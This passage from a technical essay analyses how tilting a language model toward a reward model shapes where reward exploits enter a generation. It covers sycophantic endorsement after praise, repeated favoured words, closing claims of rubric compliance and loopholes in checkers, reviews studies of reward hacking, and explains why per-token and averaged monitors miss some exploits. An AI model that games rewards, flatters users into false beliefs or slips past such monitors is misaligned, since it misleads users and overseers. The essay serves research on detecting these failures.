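Twisted sequential Monte Carlo spreads the risk over many texts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply it to language models. In its simplest form:

1. Start with K empty replies and set ĥ_0 = 1.
2. Extend each reply by one token from the reference policy.
3. Give each reply the weight ĥ_t/ĥ_{t−1}. At the last token, use exp(η r) in place of ĥ_t.
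4. Draw K replies with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and return to step 2. At the end, draw one reply instead.

The sampler uses the estimate ĥ (the "twist") to favour promising beginnings and applies the true reward at the end. The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of Z(x), however poor ĥ is. By Jensen's inequality, the expected logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on log Z(x). Zhao and colleagues test the sampler by comparing this bound with an upper bound, which requires one exact sample from the tilted policy. The gap between the two bounds limits the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the tilted policy, in both directions.

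How many replies are needed? Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the largest error in the probability of any event is at most

T · √( C (1 + D) / K ),

where C is the largest factor by which the tilt multiplies a token's probability, and D measures the error of ĥ. The required K thus grows like T², not exponentially. But the constants are large. With 1,000 tokens, C = 2 and a perfect ĥ, the bound falls to 0.1 only at K = 200 million. The true requirement may be much smaller, although Golowich and colleagues show that this procedure needs at least about √T replies even when ĥ is perfect. Sampling each token directly from the exact rule would need only one.

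*Sampling for Quality* (2026) notes that resampling also removes variety. If 64 replies have equal weights and the procedure resamples after every token, all survivors descend from a single reply about 125 tokens earlier, on average. Unequal weights make that common ancestor more recent. Near the end of a 1,000-token text, the candidates therefore share almost their entire opening, so the true reward can no longer correct a bad choice there. Resampling only when the weights become uneven delays the loss, and rewriting parts of the surviving texts can restore some variety.

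A closer match to the tilted policy doesn't always mean better answers, because sampling from that policy and solving the problem are different goals. When Golowich and colleagues tested language models on a task where they could control the error of ĥ, a larger error predicted worse sampling. On competition mathematics, resampling with 32 replies beat best-of-32 on most problems, but a more accurate ĥ didn't go with higher answer accuracy, and often went with lower.

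### Guidance in diffusion models

For diffusion models, *Are we really tilting?* works out exactly what happens when a sampler replaces h with an average over a few rollouts. Each denoising step is small, so the random errors average out, but the bias of log ĥ remains. With one rollout, the sampler follows the expected reward instead of the soft value.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, a reward of −(x − a)² and η = 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two thirds of the way to a and reduces the variance to 0.33. With one rollout per step, the mean moves 108% of the way, past the point with the highest reward, and the variance falls to 0.14. The guidance is too strong early on because the expected reward does not account for the chance to correct a poor sample later. *Are we really tilting?* proposes reducing the tilt strength while the final sample is still uncertain, a correction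 that is exact for Gaussians of this kind. In a test with an image generator rewarded for brightness in one region, the reduced guidance kept a welder that the usual guidance had removed from the picture.

The same error can affect token probabilities. In the earlier example with A and B, using the expected reward to estimate h made B too likely when the tilt was strong. So a poor estimate of h doesn't always weaken the tilt at the start of a text.

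The estimated guidance is too weak to shift probability between separate modes. Suppose that, without guidance, a diffusion sampler lands in a good or a bad mode with equal probability, and the bad mode's reward is lower by R. The exact tilt chooses the good mode with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηR)), but guidance from any finite number of rollouts leaves it at one half. The proof doesn't carry over to tokens, because the diffusion sampler follows the gradient of the reward, which is zero inside each mode, whereas a token sampler compares the estimates for different tokens. Keeping the best of n guided samples raises the probability to 1 − 2^(−n), which does not depend on R. At ηR = 1, the exact tilt gives 0.73 and best-of-4 gives 0.94.

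### Rare successes and a late tilt

For a language model, the equivalent failure occurs when successful endings are too rare to appear among the rollouts. Suppose a reply has ten forks, and the reference policy chooses the correct option at each with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 if all ten choices are correct and 0 otherwise, and η = 5. The sampler draws eight new rollouts after each option at every fork. The table gives its average probability of choosing the correct option, given that all earlier choices were correct.

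| Fork | Exact tilt | Eight rollouts per option | Chance that a rollout after the right turn succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds. At the first fork, all of them usually fail and the sampler follows the reference policy. It approaches the exact tilt only when few forks remain. Overall, it succeeds 2.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% under the exact tilt and 0.1% under the reference policy.

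A learned value function could find the early forks by pooling data. Among 100,000 reference texts, about 98 take the correct branch at every fork, including the first. Pooling helps with a new prompt only if the network can identify the correct branch there too.

If a steered model departs from its reference policy only near the outcome, the early choices may not matter, or the estimator may have missed their effect. Drawing 5,000 reference rollouts after each option at an early fork can show which is true. At the first fork in this example, about ten rollouts would succeed after the correct turn and none after the wrong one.

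## Where would a reward-model exploit enter a generation?

Rollouts can also locate an exploit if one counts how many continuations contain it rather than how many succeed. If the share containing the exploit jumps at some token, the exploit entered there, even if its wording appears hundreds of tokens later.

### The entry point

Let E be the set of finished texts that contain the exploit, and let 1_E be 1 for texts in E and 0 for all others. Given the first t tokens, the tilted policy finishes the text as y with probability π_ref(y | y_{≤t}) · exp(η r)/h_t. Adding this up over the texts in E gives the probability that the finished text will contain the exploit:

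q_t = E_ref[ 1_E · exp(η r) | y_{≤t} ] / h_t(y_{≤t})

As the text grows, q_t moves up and down and ends at 0 or 1. The exploit enters at the token where q_t jumps.

On the ordinary probability scale, this jump can be hard to see. If the tilted policy exploits the reward 96% of the time, q_t starts at 0.96 and can rise by only 0.04. It helps to compare q_t with p_t, the probability that the reference policy would finish the text with the exploit. Bayes' rule relates their odds:

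q_t/(1 − q_t) = [ p_t/(1 − p_t) ] · E_ref[ exp(η r) | E, y_{≤t} ] / E_ref[ exp(η r) | not E, y_{≤t} ]

If the reward has only two values, and the value with the exploit is higher by Δ, the last factor is exp(ηΔ) at every position. Each token then multiplies the odds of the exploit under both policies by the same number, so the exploit enters at the same point for both. In a text that ends with the exploit, log p_t rises from log p_0 to zero, and the exploit enters at the tokens that produce most of this rise.

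### A mode chosen at the opening

Suppose the exploit has reference probability 0.001, and the reward is 1 for texts that contain it and 0.5 for texts that don't. At η = 20, the numbers match the earlier example of a rare mode with a small advantage, because η times the difference in reward is again 10. Tilting raises the probability of the exploit to 0.957. If the first token decides whether the text contains the exploit, that token accounts for the whole KL of 6.4 nats.

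An opening can also make the exploit more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose the user states a false belief, and the exploit is to endorse it. The reference policy opens with praise for the question in 1% of replies. It endorses the belief in 10% of the replies that open with praise and in none of the others.

| | Reference policy | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with praise | 0.01 | 0.957 |
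| Endorses the belief, after praise | 0.1 | 0.9996 |
| Reply endorses the belief | 0.001 | 0.957 |

The opening accounts for 4.2 of the 6.4 nats, and the endorsement for the other 2.2. A reply that praises the question and then corrects the user scores 0.5, like any other reply without the endorsement, so the tilted policy favours praise only because it makes the endorsement more likely later. A reviewer who looked only at the opening would see a harmless courtesy that had become common, and it is harmless in nine out of ten reference replies that begin with it.

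The formula for q_0 is the starting point of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who study how a tilt changes the rate at which a model agrees with false beliefs. They write the change as

q_0 − p_0 = p_0 (1 − p_0) · ( E_ref[ exp(η r) | E ] − E_ref[ exp(η r) | not E ] ) / Z(x),

and they infer that a confident reference policy, with p_0(1 − p_0) close to zero, effectively eliminates the amplification. That is right for weak tilts only. In the example p_0(1 − p_0) is 0.001, but the probability still rises by 0.956, because the last factor is close to 1,000. Roughly, a tilt overcomes the rarity of an exploit once ηΔ exceeds log(1/p_0).

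### A habit rewarded at every token

Now suppose that the reward model adds 0.093 for each use of a particular word, and that the reference policy uses the word with probability 0.001 at every token. At η = 20, the tilt multiplies the odds of the word by 6.4. A reply of 1,000 tokens then contains the word 6.4 times on average instead of once. The total KL is again 6.4 nats, but no position contributes more than 0.0064 nats.

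An exploit that is a habit, such as repeating a word, enters a generation at several points rather than one. If we count the exploit as using the word at least four times, its probability rises from 2% to 88%, and each of the first four uses raises p_t, wherever it occurs.

If the score is bounded, so is the total KL, and the habit must weaken as replies get longer.

### A closing feature

Finally, suppose the exploit is a last sentence claiming that the reply meets every requirement. The reference policy adds such a sentence with probability 0.001, whatever came before, and the reward is again 1 with the exploit and 0.5 without it. Every beginning then has the same h, so the tilted policy matches the reference policy until the last sentence, where all 6.4 nats of KL divergence between them arise.

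| 1,000-token reply | Mode at the opening | Habit | Closing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.001, at the first token | 0.001, at each token | 0.001, at the closing |
| Tilted probability | 0.957 | 0.0064, at each token | 0.957 |
| Total KL (nats) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Largest KL at one position | 6.4 | 0.0064 | 6.4 |

Part of the exploit can enter earlier if the probability of the claim depends on what came before. Suppose half of the reference replies are formal, and only these ever end with the claim, with probability 0.002. The tilt then raises the share of formal replies from 50% to 98%. This shift accounts for only 0.6 of the 6.4 nats, so most of the exploit still enters at the end, but nearly every reply is now formal from the first sentence.

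### Which patterns do learned rewards produce?

The three patterns follow from the tilt formula, given the assumed rewards and reference probabilities. Researchers have measured many features that learned rewards wrongly favour, but linking any of them to one of the patterns is mostly conjecture, because the studies compare finished texts and do not estimate p_t at intermediate steps.

#### Openings

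Some judge models mark a response correct when it contains only a generic opening phrase that announces a solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed this when a training run collapsed into such phrases (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). In later tests, two open judge models with about 70 billion parameters accepted one phrase 60% to 90% of the time.

The phrases were the entire reply, so although this looks like the opening pattern, the tests don't show that the same phrase raises the score of a full answer. In the collapsed run, replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and stopping so early is probably much rarer under the reference policy than the phrase itself. If the reference policy used the phrase in 20% of replies and stopped right after it one time in 10,000, the phrase would account for 1.6 nats of the exploit's rarity and the stop for 9.2, so the exploit would enter at the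 end-of-text token.

#### Agreement and flattery

Agreeing with the user is a better candidate for a fork, since a reply usually endorses or corrects a claim at an identifiable point. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares replies that differ only in the answer they state, so any difference in reward must come from the answer. It tests five reward models on cases where they score the correct answer higher when the user suggests nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored that answer higher in 12% to 87% of these cases, depending on the model and the benchmark.

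Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies for each of many prompts that contained a false suggestion. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts for moderate selection. With a strong tilt, the average reward doesn't reliably predict whether agreement becomes more common, because a few agreeing replies with extreme scores can reverse the effect. Neither study shows whether an earlier token, such as opening praise, had already made agreement likely.

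#### Length, format and wording

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote replies to strengthen one feature at a time and compared the preferences of models and people. Models rated the version with list formatting higher in 89.5% of cases and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Across all five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the models' ratings differed from the human majority preference 39.4% of the time. Disagreement between reward models and people was lowest for lists, at about 15%, and was more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

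List formatting, jargon and a preference for length probably enter a generation in different ways. A reply commits to a list at one or two positions, so list formatting should behave like a mode. Jargon depends on many separate word choices, which makes it a habit. A preference for length acts wherever the reference policy might otherwise stop, mostly at the ends of sentences and paragraphs.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced this habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward scored replies with creature words above other replies to the same problem. No evaluation score or training metric had revealed the habit, and a single mention could pass as charming.

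The tilt formula explains only part of this case. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Some of that difference comes from the personality's instructions, which ask for playful language. During training, mentions also increased by almost the same proportion in samples without those instructions, where the reward didn't apply. An exact tilt treats each prompt separately, so it would not have changed those samples. OpenAI attributes the spread to generalisation and to later training on model-written text.

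#### Rubrics and closing claims

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge model checks separately. In a medical run examined in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the base model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward the presence of some content, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer replies to the same prompt met more of these criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical consultation, where coverage rose by five points and appropriateness fell by 28.

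When the reward is a sum over rubric criteria, the exploit falls between one that enters at a single decision point and one that is spread throughout the reply. If the rubric has 20 criteria, the tilted policy should differ from the base model mainly at the 20 or so places where the reply could include or omit a required item. The number of criteria is fixed by the rubric and doesn't grow with the length of the reply.

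The evidence for closing features is thin. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a standard disclaimer at the end of a reply can satisfy a safety criterion without any reasoning about safety. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a keyword search flagged claims of compliance with the rubric in 75.2% of replies after one training procedure and 1.7% after another. When the same judge regraded the flagged replies with instructions to ignore bare claims, the first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The counts don't distinguish claims at the end of a reply from claims elsewhere, so they fit a closing feature and a habit equally well.

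### When is the reward secured?

Truncating a text comes closest to measuring q_t directly. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. They cut each reasoning trace at several points, forced the model to answer immediately, and recorded the average reward. In one setting, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The model that had learned to use this loophole could earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while a model trained without the loophole needed almost all of its reasoning.

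In another setting, the checker accepted any negative number. Some models reasoned normally and then added a minus sign to the final answer, so the text showed the exploit only at the end. But when Wang, Joshi and colleagues forced the models to answer early, those answers were also negative.

An early reward therefore doesn't imply an early entry point. The trained model would have added the minus sign after almost any beginning, so q_t was high throughout. The reasoning had not made a negative answer more likely, and p_t would probably have stayed low until the sign appeared. Finding the entry point requires letting the reference model finish the truncated texts. Forcing an answer also interrupts the model's normal behaviour, so the measured reward only approximates what either policy would receive by continuing.

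A model may also settle on an answer early for innocent reasons, either because the problem is easy or because the model writes more reasoning than it needs. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), which measures how early a model settles on its own final answer, treats early commitment as grounds for suspicion, not proof.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) use a model's internal activations to estimate when reward hacking occurs during a generation. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking and trained classifiers to distinguish their activations from those of normally tuned versions. During reasoning, the signal was strongest early in Llama and late in Qwen, while in Falcon the timing depended on the share of hacking examples in the training data. This is consistent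 with the entry point depending on the reference policy as well as the reward. But the models were trained to imitate examples rather than optimised against a reward, and the classifiers may respond to other differences between the two kinds of fine-tuning.

### What follows for detection

A monitor with access to both models can compute the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at each position and flag any position where it exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 nats would catch the opening mode and the closing feature in the table but miss the habit, whose divergence never exceeds 0.0064 nats.

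Averaging over the text removes this difference. All three patterns average 0.0064 nats per token, so a fork of 6.4 nats looks the same as a slight change in vocabulary. The classifier-based monitor of Wilhelm and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it averages its estimates over the whole reasoning trace and raises an alarm above 0.5. If it gave 20 tokens a score of 1 and the other 480 a score of 0.1, the average would be 0.14, too low to raise an alarm.

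Alarms also go off for legitimate changes. In the DAPO model discussed earlier, the KL exceeded 0.16 nats at hundreds of positions per response, in ordinary training on mathematics. The total KL doesn't distinguish exploits from legitimate changes either. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that it rose in much the same way with and without a loophole.

An alarm therefore needs a follow-up, such as sampling continuations from the reference model. In the example with praise, 30 continuations sampled after the praise have a 96% chance of including at least one endorsement, compared with 3% for 30 sampled from the start of the reply. An auditor who knows which exploit to look for can find the entry point this way, although a small sample can miss rare endings.

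Editing the text locates the exploit at a different point. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a reply's score among its sentences by replacing one sentence at a time and measuring the change in reward. In the example with praise, replacing the praise leaves the score unchanged, but replacing the endorsement lowers it by 0.5. These edits find the passage that raises the reward, but they can miss the earlier choice that made that passage likely.

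The best way to detect a habit is to pool many replies. Ten reference replies of 1,000 tokens would contain the favoured word about 10 times, and ten tilted ones about 64 times. But it is hard to know which word to count. OpenAI found the source of its models' habit by comparing training outputs with and without creature words for the same task, but only after users and employees had noticed the words.

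### Exploits that the reference policy almost never produces

All of this assumes that the tilted policy is a reasonable approximation of the trained one. Under an exact tilt, an extremely rare exploit stays rare. At η = 20 and a reward difference of 0.5, a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ rises only to about 0.00002. A trained policy might still learn such an exploit, since many training runs have no KL penalty and each update changes which outputs the policy is likely to sample next.

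Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which exploit would take hold first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with judge models as the only reward, and tracked 14 kinds of worthless reply. For each kind, they calculated an exposure: the rate at which the starting policy produced it, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it and scaled to the 256 responses in a training step. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first one had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only six of those runs.

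The starting policy produced these replies in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for any exploit to develop naturally, and runs from the unmodified policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu, Zhao and Qin therefore added the exploits to the data for a short fine-tuning stage. They replaced about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and only 3% to 3.8% in six further runs, where exposure again predicted the first exploit every time.

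The exact tilt gives the same ranking, but its shares differ from those seen in training. With an accept-or-reject reward and a strong tilt, each kind of reply gets a share of the probability equal to its production rate times its acceptance rate, divided by the acceptance rate of all replies. The exploited pattern with the lowest exposure earned about two rewards per 256 responses at the start, and the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of all responses. At that acceptance rate, an exact tilt would give the pattern a share of at most about 4%. In training, a winning exploit could fill most of the samples, because these runs had no KL penalty to hold the policy to the tilted shares.

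Later exploits were also harder to predict. In three of four runs designed to separate exposure from acceptance rate, a second pattern replaced the first by step 300, although it started with lower exposure. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, which mattered once the first was common. *SimHack* (2026) adds that a policy that rarely exploits the reward at the start may still find an exploit and amplify it quickly, so the initial rate does not determine when exploitation becomes dominant. These findings are compatible because Lyu, Zhao and Qin rank exploits within a run, while *SimHack* compares different starting policies.

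The objection is therefore strongest for exploits that a policy reaches through intermediate steps, each of which earns some reward. Sampling continuations from the original reference model won't show where such an exploit enters, because none of them will contain it. We can still take a text that contains the exploit and compute each token's probability under both the reference model and the trained policy. A much higher probability under the trained policy at one token would indicate a fork, while slightly higher probabilities at many tokens would indicate a habit. However, when there are several intermediate policies between the two models, either pattern may differ from the one an exact tilt would produce.
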